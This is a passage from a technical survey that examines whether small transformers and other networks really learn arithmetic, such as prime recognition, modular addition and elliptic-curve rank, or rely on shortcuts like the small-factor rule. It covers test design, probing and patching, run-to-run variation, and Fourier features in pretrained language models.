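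This evidence is much more detailed than Charton's or Lowry-Duda's, but the classifier was separate from the network, whose own output layer gave its ten largest weights to other neurons. Still, the 20 neurons pushed the output towards rank 0 far more strongly on rank-0 curves, so the network seems to use them, though not as efficiently as it could.

Another concern is that a network could recognise relatives of its training curves. *Twist Class Redundancy Drives the Prediction of Traces of Frobenius* (Babei, Shah and Kebe, 2026) demonstrates the problem on a related task, predicting one missing trace from the others. Curves that are quadratic twists of each other have the same traces, apart from sign, at all but a few primes. A method that looked up such relatives scored 0.79 for the trace at 97, on a scale where 0 means no relation to the truth and 1 is perfect. Earlier transformers had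 scored 0.51. The paper doesn't show that those transformers used this shortcut, only that it would be enough to beat them. In the rank experiment, accuracy was essentially unchanged on test curves with no such relatives in the training data, so looking up twists can't explain the result.

Convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the list of traces, provide some independent support. In *Murmurations, Mestre–Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves*, Bieri, Costa and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to predict the rank, with 99.81% accuracy for conductors up to 10,000. Bieri and colleagues measured how strongly the score for each rank responded to a small change in each trace. Early in training, the importance of the primes rose and fell in waves. Later it declined as the primes got larger, much like the Mestre–Nagao weights.

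That resemblance is weaker evidence than the match in the transformer's neurons. Adding up the responses to small changes reproduced the network's scores well in the first three epochs but poorly later, when the importance of the primes came to resemble the Mestre–Nagao weights.

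## Can a transformer learn to recognise primes?

Researchers have trained several networks to tell primes from composites. The one with the most detailed published results identified over 99% of the primes in its test, but it seems to have learned only to reject multiples of 2, 3 and 5.

### What simple rules can score

Always answering "composite" is right for 92.2% of the numbers below a million, so a model can score high accuracy without having learned to recognise primes. For example, Lee and Kim (2024), in *Exploring Prime Number Classification*, mention an earlier model that scored 84% on numbers up to 9,999. If its test numbers were a fair sample of that range, always answering "composite" would have scored 87.7%.

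Looking at each class separately is more informative. Recall on primes is the share of primes that a classifier labels prime, and recall on composites is the share of composites that it labels composite. Precision is the share of the numbers it labels prime that are prime.

The small-factor rule classifies a number as prime if no prime from a short list divides it. It never rejects a prime larger than those on the list, and a longer list identifies more composites. The table shows how well the rule performs on numbers between one and three million.

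| Primes on the list | Recall on composites | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.7% | 13.8% |
| 2 and 3 | 71.6% | 20.7% |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 78.8% | 25.9% |
| All up to 13 | 86.8% | 36.1% |
| All up to 31 | 91.0% | 45.2% |
| All up to 1,723 | 100% | 100% |

A complete test must also catch composites with no small factors. With 2, 3 and 5 on the list, the rule calls 91 prime, because 91 = 7 × 13. Fermat's little theorem offers a test that doesn't look for factors at all. If *n* is prime and doesn't divide *a*, then *a*ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*. The number 91 passes this test for *a* = 3, because 3⁹⁰ leaves 1, but 2⁹⁰ leaves 64, which proves that 91 is composite. (A few composites, such as 561, pass for every *a* that shares no factor with them, so practical tests add further checks.)

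Finding 2⁹⁰ modulo 91 by the usual method takes six squarings and three multiplications, each of which starts from the previous result. A 100-digit number requires over 300 squarings in a row. A transformer with a few layers has no obvious way to do this in a single pass, but it could test divisibility by several small primes at the same time.

Balancing the test set between primes and composites, as Singhal and colleagues did, doesn't remove the shortcut of checking for small factors. Their numbers include no multiples of 2 or 5, but if the numbers are large and the composites are a random sample, testing divisibility by only 3, 7, 11 and 13 still identifies about 52% of the composites, which gives an accuracy of 76%.

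### A network with 99% recall

Lee and Kim combined a ResNet, a type of network designed for images, with a transformer. They trained it on the integers below one million and reported results for those between one million and three million. The table compares these results with the small-factor rule for 2, 3 and 5.

| | Network | Rule, 1–3 million | Rule, 0–3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on primes | 99.94% | 100% | 100% |
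| Recall on composites | 79.04% | 78.78% | 79.05% |
| Precision | 27.04% | 25.93% | 27.10% |
| Accuracy | 80.55% | 80.25% | 80.56% |

There are 138,318 primes and 1,861,682 composites between 1 million and 3 million. The rule rejects multiples of 2, 3 or 5, which make up 22 of every 30 consecutive numbers, so it rejects about 1,466,667 of the composites, or 78.8%.

The network's results match the rule even better over the whole range from zero to three million. Its recall, precision and accuracy are consistent with one another only if about 7.2% of the test numbers were prime. That is the proportion of primes below three million, but between one million and three million it is 6.9%. Lee and Kim may therefore have included the training range when they calculated these figures.

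In another test on numbers between four and six million, they report 78% recall on composites and 24% precision. The rule would score 78.4% and 24.3%.

The encoding explains why the network would learn this rule. Lee and Kim represented each number by a single 1 in a 150 × 150 × 150 array, with 0 everywhere else. The three coordinates of the 1 are the number's digits in base 150. The last coordinate is therefore *n* mod 150, which is enough to reject multiples of 2, 3 and 5. To test divisibility by any other prime, the network would have to combine all three coordinates.

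The network also responded to changes in how errors were weighted much as a classifier would if it sorted numbers into just two groups, "certainly composite" and "possibly prime". Lee and Kim penalised errors on primes more heavily than errors on composites because primes are rare. A number that passes the checks for 2, 3 and 5 has about a 26% chance of being prime, so calling it prime lowers the expected penalty once errors on primes count about three times as much. With a weight of 3, the network classified no primes correctly. Its recall on primes began to rise at a weight of 5, and changing the weight between 7 and 25 made no significant difference.

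Lee and Kim also looked at which composites the network called prime. About 98% of these errors were consistent, which they take to be a persistent problem with certain numbers. The error rate was 71% for composites with two prime factors, 30% for those with three, 8% for four and 1.5% for five. The small-factor rule predicts such a decline, since a number with more prime factors is more likely to have a small one.

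The exact rates fit the rule less well, since it would pass only about 61% of the composites with two prime factors. However, Lee and Kim's rates also disagree with their overall result. The rates imply about 460,000 errors on composites between one and three million, while the reported recall implies about 390,000. Their breakdown therefore supports the general pattern but can't confirm the rule precisely.

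Lee and Kim, by contrast, argue that the network can't be using the sieve of Eratosthenes, which crosses out the multiples of each prime in turn, and that it may have recognised deeper mathematical properties. In their experiments, the network did about as well when they left out the first 10,000 integers, which contain the small primes. It did only slightly worse when they trained it on numbers below 100,000. All composites in that range have a prime factor below 317, but some test numbers have no prime factor below 1,700.

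These experiments are good evidence against a complete sieve, as is the network's failure to reject a fifth of composites. But they aren't evidence against a sieve that uses only 2, 3 and 5. The network can learn that rule from any of the training ranges, because each contains many multiples of these primes. Lee and Kim also tried numbers starting at 10⁸ and 10¹², but the network can learn the rule from those too, because counting from a new starting point only shifts the last coordinate by a fixed amount.

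### Are the primes random?

*Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution* (Kolpakov and Rocke, 2024) argues that no machine-learning model can predict primes well. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string is algorithmically random if no program much shorter than the string can print it, so it has no pattern to learn.

Kolpakov and Rocke write the primes up to *N* as a string with a 1 at each prime position and a 0 everywhere else. For *N* = 10, the string is 0110101000, with ones at 2, 3, 5 and 7. They treat the roughly *N*/ln *N* primes up to *N* as independent random draws, each carrying about ln *N* units of information. The total is about *N*, as much as a random string of that length contains, so they conclude that the string is almost surely incompressible for large *N*.

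But a short program can print this string for any *N* by testing each number in turn with trial division. Only the part of the program that stores *N* must grow. Even without such a program, the string is compressible because primes are rare. Among the numbers below 2²⁴, 6.4% are prime, and a code that uses only this fact needs about 0.34 bits per number instead of 1.

Kolpakov and Rocke concede that a program can list the primes and that their independence assumption doesn't seem to hold fully. They reply that the primes up to 2ᴺ still take about *N* − log₂ *N* bits to describe, which is close to *N* when *N* is large. But the description should be compared with the length of the string for those primes, which is 2ᴺ digits, not *N*. With *N* = 24, a fixed program with about 24 bits of input can print almost 16.8 million digits.

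A longer version of the argument, Kolpakov and Rocke's *On the impossibility of discovering a formula for primes using AI* (2024), concludes that the locations of the primes are statistically independent of one another. It also claims that a model can't reliably predict the next prime from all earlier ones, and that no formula for primes is learnable. But the locations do depend on one another. For example, 2 and 3 are the only consecutive numbers that are both prime. The earlier primes also determine the next one, since it is the first larger number that none of them divides.

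None of this shows that a network can learn to recognise primes. A short program can identify them, so there is a pattern, but training might be unable to find it. Parity has an even simpler program, yet transformers trained only on the final answer often fail to learn it.

### Low true-positive rates

Kolpakov and Rocke also tested their claim with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They gave it the binary digits of every number below 2¹⁸ or 2²⁴, training it on 80% of the numbers and testing it on the rest. They report true-positive rates of 3.0% and 2.2%, and take the decline as support for their theory.

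These rates are shares of all numbers, not of the primes, so they fall partly because primes become rarer. Dividing by the number of primes gives a different result.

| | Below 2¹⁸ | Below 2²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of numbers that are prime | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Primes called prime, as a share of all numbers | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Recall on primes | 33.7% | 34.8% |
| Composites called prime | 30.0% | 32.1% |

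Recall on primes didn't fall as the numbers got larger. But the model labelled composites as prime nearly as often as it did primes, so it was hardly better than guessing.

The XGBoost model also did much worse than its input allows. The last binary digit is enough to tell whether a number is odd, and calling every odd number below 2²⁴ prime would identify all the primes except 2 while wrongly including 47% of the composites. XGBoost should have no trouble learning a rule based on one digit, so there was probably a problem with the training or the choice of settings. A failure like this can't establish that primes are unlearnable, just as the failures of Lowry-Duda's transformers didn't show that their inputs lacked the information.

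Kolpakov and Rocke cite an earlier experiment by Yang-Hui He, in which a neural network had a true-positive rate of about 0.1%. The rate may be so low because a classifier normally answers "prime" only when it assigns that answer a probability above 50%. A number below 2²⁴ that is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 has a 24% chance of being prime, so the best answer is still "composite".

A number with no detected factor has a better than 50% chance of being prime only once the classifier can check every prime up to 71, or up to 101 for numbers close to 2²⁴. A network could therefore learn to detect multiples of the first 19 primes and still call every number composite, unless it could also tell which numbers were small. Its probabilities would contain information about small factors, but its true-positive rate would be zero. This can't explain the XGBoost result, because that model called about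 32% of numbers prime.

### Numbers of any length

Another question is whether a transformer with a fixed number of layers could express a primality test, however it was trained. Researchers usually study this by comparing transformers with shallow circuits, such as those in AC0 and TC0. The class AC0[*p*] lies between these two and extends AC0 with gates that check whether the number of ones among their inputs is a multiple of a fixed prime *p*.

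*A Lower Bound for Primality* (Allender, Saks and Shparlinski, 1999) proved that primality is outside AC0[*p*] for every prime *p*. This means that a constant-depth circuit of AND, OR, NOT and mod-*p* gates can recognise *n*-bit primes only if its number of gates grows exponentially with some power of *n*. The proof shows that small constant-depth circuits could compute the majority function if they had extra gates that recognise primes. Majority is known to be outside AC0[*p*], so primality must be too.

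In the first of the proof's two steps, a circuit uses primality gates to check whether a small odd prime *p* divides a number *x*. It adds and subtracts many multiples of *p* and tests whether any of the results are prime. If *p* divides *x*, every result is a multiple of *p*, so none can be prime except *p* itself, which the circuit ignores. If *p* doesn't divide *x*, some of the results will be prime, because primes occur regularly among numbers with any nonzero remainder modulo *p*. For example, adding 3 to 10 gives 13, which is prime, so 3 can't divide 10.

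In the second step, the circuit uses these divisibility checks to count the ones in a string. Every power of 4 leaves remainder 1 modulo 3, so inserting a zero between neighbouring bits produces a number with the same remainder modulo 3 as the count of ones. For example, the string 1011 becomes 1000101, which is binary for 69. Since 3 divides 69, the count of ones is a multiple of 3. The same method works for other odd primes with different numbers of inserted zeros. By the Chinese remainder theorem, enough of these remainders determine the exact count, which shows whether at least half the bits are ones.

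The argument shows that suitable circuits exist but gives no efficient way to build them, because the first step depends on happening to choose multiples that work for every *x*. Allender and colleagues say it seems obvious that recognising multiples of 3 is no harder than recognising composites, and they ask for a more direct proof.

TC0 is AC0 with majority gates added, so shallow circuits with primality gates can compute everything in TC0. In this sense, primality is at least as hard as any function in TC0. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena proved with their primality test that it is also in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

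The theorem leaves open whether primality is in TC0. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC0, so if primality is outside TC0, no such transformer can test numbers of every length in a single pass. If primality is in TC0, a suitable transformer might exist, but training might not find it. Chain of thought avoids this limit because a transformer could then follow one of the known tests step by step.

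### Numbers in a fixed range

The limits on circuits apply only when the numbers can be arbitrarily long. A small transformer can be exact on numbers below a fixed size, as Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*. They had an AI agent write a transformer's weights directly, without training. One task was to find the smallest prime factor of a number below 100,000. A prime's smallest prime factor is the number itself, so the answer also shows whether the number is prime.

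The best transformer has two layers and works as follows.

1. Attention weights the decimal digits by powers of ten, which recovers the number *n* as a single quantity.
2. The first feed-forward layer has one neuron for each of the 65 primes up to 316, which is enough because 317² is above 100,000. The neuron for *p* computes max(0, 1 + 10,000 (cos(2π*n*/*p*) − 1)), which is 1 if *p* divides *n* and 0 otherwise.
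3. If several neurons are active, the one for the smallest prime suppresses the others.
4. The second layer outputs that prime or, if no neuron is active, copies the input.

For example, 3,127 is 53 × 59, so the neurons for 53 and 59 are both active and the output is 53. The cosines are the same kind that trained networks use to add modulo a prime.

All the agent's best transformers for this task classified all 2,000 new test numbers correctly, and the construction should be exact for every number from 2 to 99,999. But it requires high numerical precision, because the neuron for 313 must distinguish a cosine of 1 from one of 0.9998. It also becomes impractical for large numbers. Covering numbers below 2²⁴ would take 564 of these neurons, and covering 100-digit numbers would take nearly 10⁴⁸.

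A hand-written solution doesn't show that training would find a similar one. Even divisibility by a single prime can be difficult to learn if the notation doesn't make it easy to see. Wu and colleagues also trained convolutional and recurrent networks to find remainders modulo 3, and these scored 34.0% and 33.0%, about the same as guessing. A network that can't learn to recognise multiples of 3 has little chance of learning a sieve with 65 primes. Lee and Kim's encoding avoided the problem for 2, 3 and 5 but not for larger primes.

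### Predicting primes from the numbers before them

Breccia, Gerace and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees*, studied a different problem, in which the model sees each number only as a tree that shows the shape of its prime factorisation. The root has one branch for each distinct prime factor, and if a prime's exponent is above 1, its branch carries a smaller tree for the exponent. The tree doesn't record which primes they are.

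They then wrote each tree as a string of bits by tracing around it, writing 1 for every step up and 0 for every step down. Every prime becomes the string 10. The numbers 6, 10, 14 and 15 all become 1010, and 12, which is 2² × 3, becomes 110010. The whole numbers written this way form a long text, which the model has to continue.

The model was a GPT-2 transformer with 12 layers and 87 million parameters, much larger than the others in this field. Breccia and colleagues trained it on passages from the text for the first 10¹¹ numbers. Given 1,024 tokens of context, it predicted about 40% of the following trees correctly. A hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical method that uses little context, scored just under 10%. The transformer did equally well on numbers near 10¹³, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, far beyond its training range.

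Precision and recall on primes were both about 0.3. Only 3% to 4% of numbers of this size are prime, so the model had learned something about where primes occur. It often confused primes with products of several distinct primes, whose strings also consist only of repeated 10s.

The context limits how well any model could do because it covers only about a thousand numbers. A prime above a thousand divides at most one number in a stretch of that length, so the earlier trees can't show where its next multiple will fall. At best, the model could work out which upcoming numbers have a factor below about a thousand. Near 10¹¹, only about half of the numbers without such a factor are prime, so even a model that used the context perfectly would often be wrong. This task, too, can therefore reward only a version of the small-factor rule.

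Some evidence suggests that the model had learned the positions of multiples of 4. One of any four consecutive numbers is divisible by 4, so there are never more than three squarefree numbers in a row. The model gave much lower probabilities to texts that broke this rule than to real ones. Breccia and colleagues claim only that this shows a statistical trace of the rule in the model's predictions, not that the model represents the reason for it.

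The model's results also split into two groups. Its accuracy was around 40% for most passages, but no better than the hidden Markov model's for others. This may be because the model sometimes failed to identify its position in the cycle of small factors, but Breccia and colleagues didn't examine its internal values, so this is a guess. Doubling the number of layers and attention heads didn't improve the results.

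In *Neural Prime Sieves*, Kakkar (2026) used a feed-forward network to classify numbers already known to be prime. One task was to distinguish twin primes, which have another prime two above or below them, from isolated primes, which don't. The inputs included each number's remainders when divided by small primes and its distance to the previous prime. Kakkar trained the network on primes up to 10⁹. As the test primes grew from 5 × 10⁸ to 10¹⁶, recall on isolated primes rose from 80.9% to 98.4%, while recall on twin primes fell from 94.3% to 52.7%.

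Kakkar argues that the rise reflects a better understanding of isolated primes, because recall doesn't depend on how common a class is. But the same pattern would appear if the network's threshold for answering "twin" had risen. Average recall across the two classes fell from 88% to 76%, so the network became worse at separating them. Its inputs also included the logarithm of the prime, which at 10¹⁶ is well outside the training range and could have shifted the threshold.

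The final figures are close to those of a simple rule that labels a prime as a twin only when the previous prime is exactly two below it, a distance the network receives as an input. This rule identifies the larger prime in each twin pair but misses the smaller one, so its recall is 50% on twin primes and 100% on isolated ones. At 10¹², a version of the network trained with a different loss function had exactly these scores. To recognise the smaller prime of a pair, the network must predict whether *p* + 2 is prime, and the remainders can rule this out only when *p* + 2 has a small factor.

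## How can a learned algorithm be told apart from a shortcut?

Comparing a network's score with that of a simple rule, such as the small-factor rule for primes, detects only shortcuts that someone has already thought of. Experimenters can also choose more carefully which inputs to hold out, rewrite the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, alter the network's internal values, and repeat the training.

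### Held-out sums can give the answer away

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Because the pairs are ordered, 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 count as separate questions, although they have the same answer. A network could memorise its training pairs, ignore the order of the two numbers, and guess when neither order was in training. If 5 + 9 is in the test set, there is a 30% chance that 9 + 5 was in the training set, so this network would get about 30% of the test pairs right without being able to add. With 80% of the pairs in training, it would get about 80% right.

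This leak can't explain a score near 100%, but it can make a partial score look like partial understanding. It also means the training set covers more than it seems to. A 30% sample has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance of missing both orders of a sum, so it contains about half of all distinct sums.

An experimenter can stop mirrored pairs from leaking test answers by keeping only one order of each pair. Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, did this for a two-layer feed-forward network with modulus 53. The network's test accuracy never rose above 85% when it trained on half of the remaining pairs, but it generalised when it trained on 80% of them. Removing mirrored pairs also reduces the number of distinct sums in training, counting a + b and b + a as one, so this result doesn't show that networks normally use mirrored pairs as a shortcut. Half of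 the ordered pairs would have covered about 75% of the distinct sums, and the network may have needed more than half of those sums to generalise.

In practice, networks that have only memorised their training data seem to treat *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* differently. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) found that a network's answers to the two didn't reliably agree until it grokked. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, found a similar link in 20 runs per task and argue that learning such symmetries drives generalisation. The link alone can't establish this, because any network that answers every sum correctly must give the same answer for both orders. The 2023 paper provides better evidence, since penalising differences between the scores for the two orders sped up training. Agreement is still a weak test of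 whether a network can add, because a network that always answered 0 would pass.

### Random sums, new combinations and longer numbers

A random split can be an even weaker test when the network receives digits. School addition needs only 200 facts, one for each combination of two digits and an incoming carry. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, points out that a random 80% of all two-digit sums contains all of these facts. A program that looks them up column by column therefore gets every held-out sum right. Shintani compared the random split with splits that withhold something specific, and also tried a version of the program that can swap the two numbers.

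| Held-out sums | Column look-up | Look-up with swapping |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | 100% | 100% |
| New pairs of final digits | 0% | 85% |
| New combinations of tens digits and carry | 0% | 70% |
| The other order of known sums | 9% | 100% |
| Sustained chains of carries | 0% | 0% |

Column look-up is a correct way to add, so a network that gives the same answers on random sums may have learned something useful. But its score on those sums doesn't show what it would do with a combination it has never been given.

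Testing on a new range of numbers doesn't catch every shortcut either, as Lee and Kim's prime classifier showed.

Testing on longer numbers can reveal a different error. In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer transformers on modular addition of numbers with up to four digits, with at least one four-digit number in each problem, and then tested them on longer numbers.

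| Modulus | Four digits | Five digits | Nine digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 101 | 100% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 150 | 100% | 33.2% | 33.7% |

All three rows fit a network that ignores all but the last four digits of each number. Modulo 100, this doesn't affect the answer, because only the last two digits matter. But 10,000 leaves remainder 1 modulo 101, so ignoring a 3 in the fifth place from the right makes the answer wrong by 3. When the longer number has five digits, the ignored digits add up to something between 1 and 18, which is never a multiple of 101, so the answer is always wrong. Modulo 150, the answer is still right whenever the ignored digits add up to a multiple of 3, which happens about a third of the time.

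The perfect score on nine-digit numbers modulo 100 is therefore no evidence that the network can handle long numbers. A test on longer inputs measures that ability only if the extra digits affect the answer.

### Moving the question

*Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (Yudin, January 2026) reported that networks can fail when a familiar question appears at a different position in the text. Two-layer transformers learned addition modulo 97 from text, one character at a time, with half of the ordered pairs in training. They answered 96.8% of the held-out sums correctly, far more than the roughly 50% they could have answered by recalling the same pair in reverse order. Yudin then put filler text before the sums to shift them to later positions. Average accuracy over seven starting positions was 14.9%, and almost all of that came from position 0.

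| Training | Position 0 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | 99.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Varied positions | 5.7% | 8.0% | 97.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Varied positions and wording, with markers | 5.0% | 22.3% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 99.3% |

Guessing scores about 1%. Yudin chose the pairs for this test at random, so about half had probably been in the training set, and the networks got those wrong too.

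Yudin sees the collapse as a sign that the networks rely on surface shortcuts. They do rely on shortcuts to read the question, but they must have had some general way to combine two numbers, or they would have failed on the held-out sums. The collapse probably happened because the networks had never used the later positions in training, a problem that also affects parity on longer strings.

The remedy was to train the networks on four versions of each sum at different positions and to penalise disagreement between the versions. The range of starting positions widened during training from 10–30 to 10–70. The full method also varied the wording and put markers around the sum. On unfamiliar wordings without markers, accuracy rose from 1.2% to 60.3% with varied positions alone and to 80.5% with the full method. But the networks still mostly failed at positions 0 and 8, which were outside the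 new training range, so they had not learned to read a sum wherever it appeared.

Shintani found that an even smaller change made accuracy collapse. A one-layer transformer trained on all two-digit sums got 92% of them right, but only 0.08% when they were padded with extra zeros, so that 49+07=056 became 049+007=0056. Including the padded format in training raised accuracy on it to 44%, but lowered accuracy on the original format to 59%.

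### Finding information and showing that the network uses it

Researchers often use probes to look for an algorithm inside a network. In the Collatz experiments, for example, the probes were simple classifiers that read remainders from internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the rest of the network may not use it. The information may also be easy to read directly from the input, like the last base-8 digit.

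Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, give a clear example. Their ten-layer transformers had to find one digit of a number *N* in base *B*. The digit at position *D*, counting from 0 on the right, is

⌊*N*/*Bᴰ*⌋ mod *B*,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For *N* = 100, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, the answer is 6, because 100 = 6 × 16 + 4. The formula suggests that a network might compute *Bᴰ*, divide *N* by it, round down and take the remainder.

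The networks were 99.8% accurate on held-out combinations of *N* and *B*. At the token for *D*, a linear probe recovered *Bᴰ* perfectly and *N*/*Bᴰ* almost perfectly, which seemed to confirm that the networks used these steps. But probes could also recover much of this information from untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well.

Darade and Thorat then used activation patching, which replaces some of a network's internal values with those from another prompt. They replaced only the information that the output positions receive from the token for *D* through attention. If this information included *N*/*Bᴰ*, patching from a prompt with a different *N* should have changed the answer. It never did, and neither did patching from a prompt with a different *B*. But when the other prompt had a different *D*, the network gave that prompt's answer 99.8% of the time.

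*D* is therefore the only information this route carries that affects the answer, even though a probe can read the quotient at the start of the route. The network might still compute the quotient elsewhere, such as at the output positions, where the three inputs come together.

Ablation is a blunter method. It removes or blocks part of the computation and measures how much performance drops, as when Nanda and colleagues deleted individual frequencies. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) applied it to two-layer transformers that match closing brackets to opening ones. Probes could recover each position's nesting depth, but removing this information from the residual stream had little effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs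 by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point when a random connection was blocked.

An ablation that does no damage is weaker evidence than one that does, because the network may have another copy of the information or another way to get the answer. Sharma and colleagues instead changed the values that determine where attention goes, and found that the nesting information played a part in directing it.

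A failed probe isn't conclusive either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the object tokens, but patching those tokens changed the model's answer.

### The case of modular exponentiation

Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, combined several kinds of evidence. They trained four-layer transformers to find the remainder when *aᵇ* is divided by *c*, with *a* and *b* up to a million and *c* up to 100. Accuracy was 13% when *a* and *b* were sampled uniformly in training, and about 80% when small values were more common.

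The network learned related moduli together. Within 25 epochs, accuracy rose from 20% to 100% for 23, 46, 69 and 92, the four multiples of 23 in the range. The network probably learned to work modulo 23 and combined the result with residues it could already find, as the Chinese remainder theorem allows. Separately memorised answers would be unlikely to produce four jumps at once.

The evidence from inside the network is harder to interpret. Africa and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the numbers from 1 to 100 along their two or three main directions of variation. They coloured the points by evenness, primality, residue modulo 5 and other properties, but saw no clear groups before or after the jump. The network could still have this information, because such a plot leaves out most of each embedding's 256 values, and later layers could compute the residues. Nguyen's multiplication networks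 also looked disordered until the numbers were in order of their logarithms.

Africa and colleagues also used patching to find the attention heads responsible for ordinary exponentiation, where *aᵇ* is smaller than *c* and the network doesn't need to take a remainder. They report that the heads in the last layer, a quarter of those they tested, are enough for full accuracy. But only 15 pairs of *a* and *b*, both at least 2, give a power below 100, so the network could have memorised them. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the network calculates powers, and even weaker evidence about how it takes remainders. It is also unclear whether the test shows that these heads are enough, because that would require replacing all the other heads, and they describe replacing the selected ones.

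### Repeating the run

Even a thorough study of one network may describe an accident of its training. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, while 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (July 2026), Ootani tested whether such rounding differences affect grokking. Ootani trained a two-layer transformer with fewer than 12,000 weights on addition modulo 10 and counted a run as successful if its held-out accuracy reached 70%. Each comparison used the same random seeds for both conditions.

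| Comparison | Seeds | Successes | Seeds with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or four processor threads | 300 | 74 and 81 | 49 |
| CPU or GPU | 100 | 86 and 85 | 19 |

The success rate hardly changed, but different seeds often succeeded. Ootani's early results had suggested that GPUs suppress grokking and that the number of threads affects how often it happens. Both effects disappeared with more seeds. The model also learned a harder task that had seemed impossible for it when the training set included more of the possible inputs.

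Ootani recommends reporting success rates over many seeds, keeping hardware settings fixed, and using the same seeds when comparing conditions. Even with ten runs, the success rate is still uncertain by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points.

Some of the networks that meet Ootani's definition of success may not have learned to add, however. There are only 100 sums modulo 10, and 80 of them were in training. A network that memorised those and ignored the order of the numbers, treating 3 + 7 and 7 + 3 as the same sum, would score about 75% on the other 20, enough to count as a success. The effect of the thread count doesn't depend on this, because changing the thread count changed the outcome for 45 to 62 seeds whether the threshold was 60%, 70% or 80%.

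The timing of a measurement can also mislead. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured the effective rank of the embeddings, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary. If *qᵢ* is the share of the embeddings' total squared size in direction *i*, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ *qᵢ* ln *qᵢ*),

which equals 10 if ten directions have equal shares.

When held-out accuracy first reached 90%, the effective rank of feed-forward networks with modulus 59 was typically three to five times its final value. In a transformer it was 1.3 to 1.5 times. At 90% accuracy, feed-forward networks with two slightly different weight sizes had effective ranks of 46 and 48, so their solutions looked equally complex. After much longer training, the ranks were about 42 and 12. For addition, the effective rank typically took another 18,000 steps to settle, about as long as the networks had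 needed to generalise.

The right time to measure also depends on the network's design. In a small comparison of transformers, 87% of the fall in effective rank came before generalisation in models without layer normalisation, but only 25% in models with it. Waiting until the value stops changing is not always enough. In some feed-forward networks, the effective rank stayed near 22 for a while after generalisation and then fell again, to about 4. Truong therefore checks that the final value has levelled off, but these networks would also have passed that check if training had stopped before the second fall.

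## Do large language models use the same mechanisms?

Researchers have found parts of the small networks' method in large language models, which learn arithmetic from general text. These models also represent numbers with sines and cosines, but mostly with periods that suit decimal notation. They combine these waves with an estimate of the answer's size, which a network that adds modulo 113 doesn't need.

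### Waves with decimal periods

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had pretrained on web text. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it got 99.7% of held-out sums right.

The scores that the model's layers gave to candidate answers contained strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, along with much longer ones. For 15 + 93, a wave with period 2 raises the scores of even numbers, and a wave with period 10 raises the scores of numbers ending in 8. The long waves raise the scores of numbers near 108, so 108 gets the highest combined score.

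Zhou and colleagues removed these waves from the outputs of the model's layers to test whether the model depends on them. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal. Short waves have a period of about 10 or less.

| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |

Removing long waves from the feed-forward layers typically made the model's answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100, while removing short waves from attention made them wrong by less than 6. So the feed-forward layers mainly supply the size of the answer, and attention mainly supplies its remainders. The division isn't strict, because removing short waves from both did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

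The short waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same design from scratch on the same sums, it had no clear short waves, scored 94.4% and was often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, scored 54.0% when trained from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when it used a pretrained model's number embeddings.

Text seems to produce such waves very easily. Fu and colleagues found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained language model they examined, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people favour round numbers. Finding the waves in a model is therefore not evidence that it can do arithmetic.

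A better test is whether a simple classifier can predict a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 96 modulo 2, 64 modulo 5 and 85 modulo 10 for a transformer with 300 million parameters trained on ordinary text. It did little better than guessing modulo 3, 7 and 9. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping only how often each number appeared overall, the waves remained but the classifier's score fell to chance.

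### Numbers on a helix

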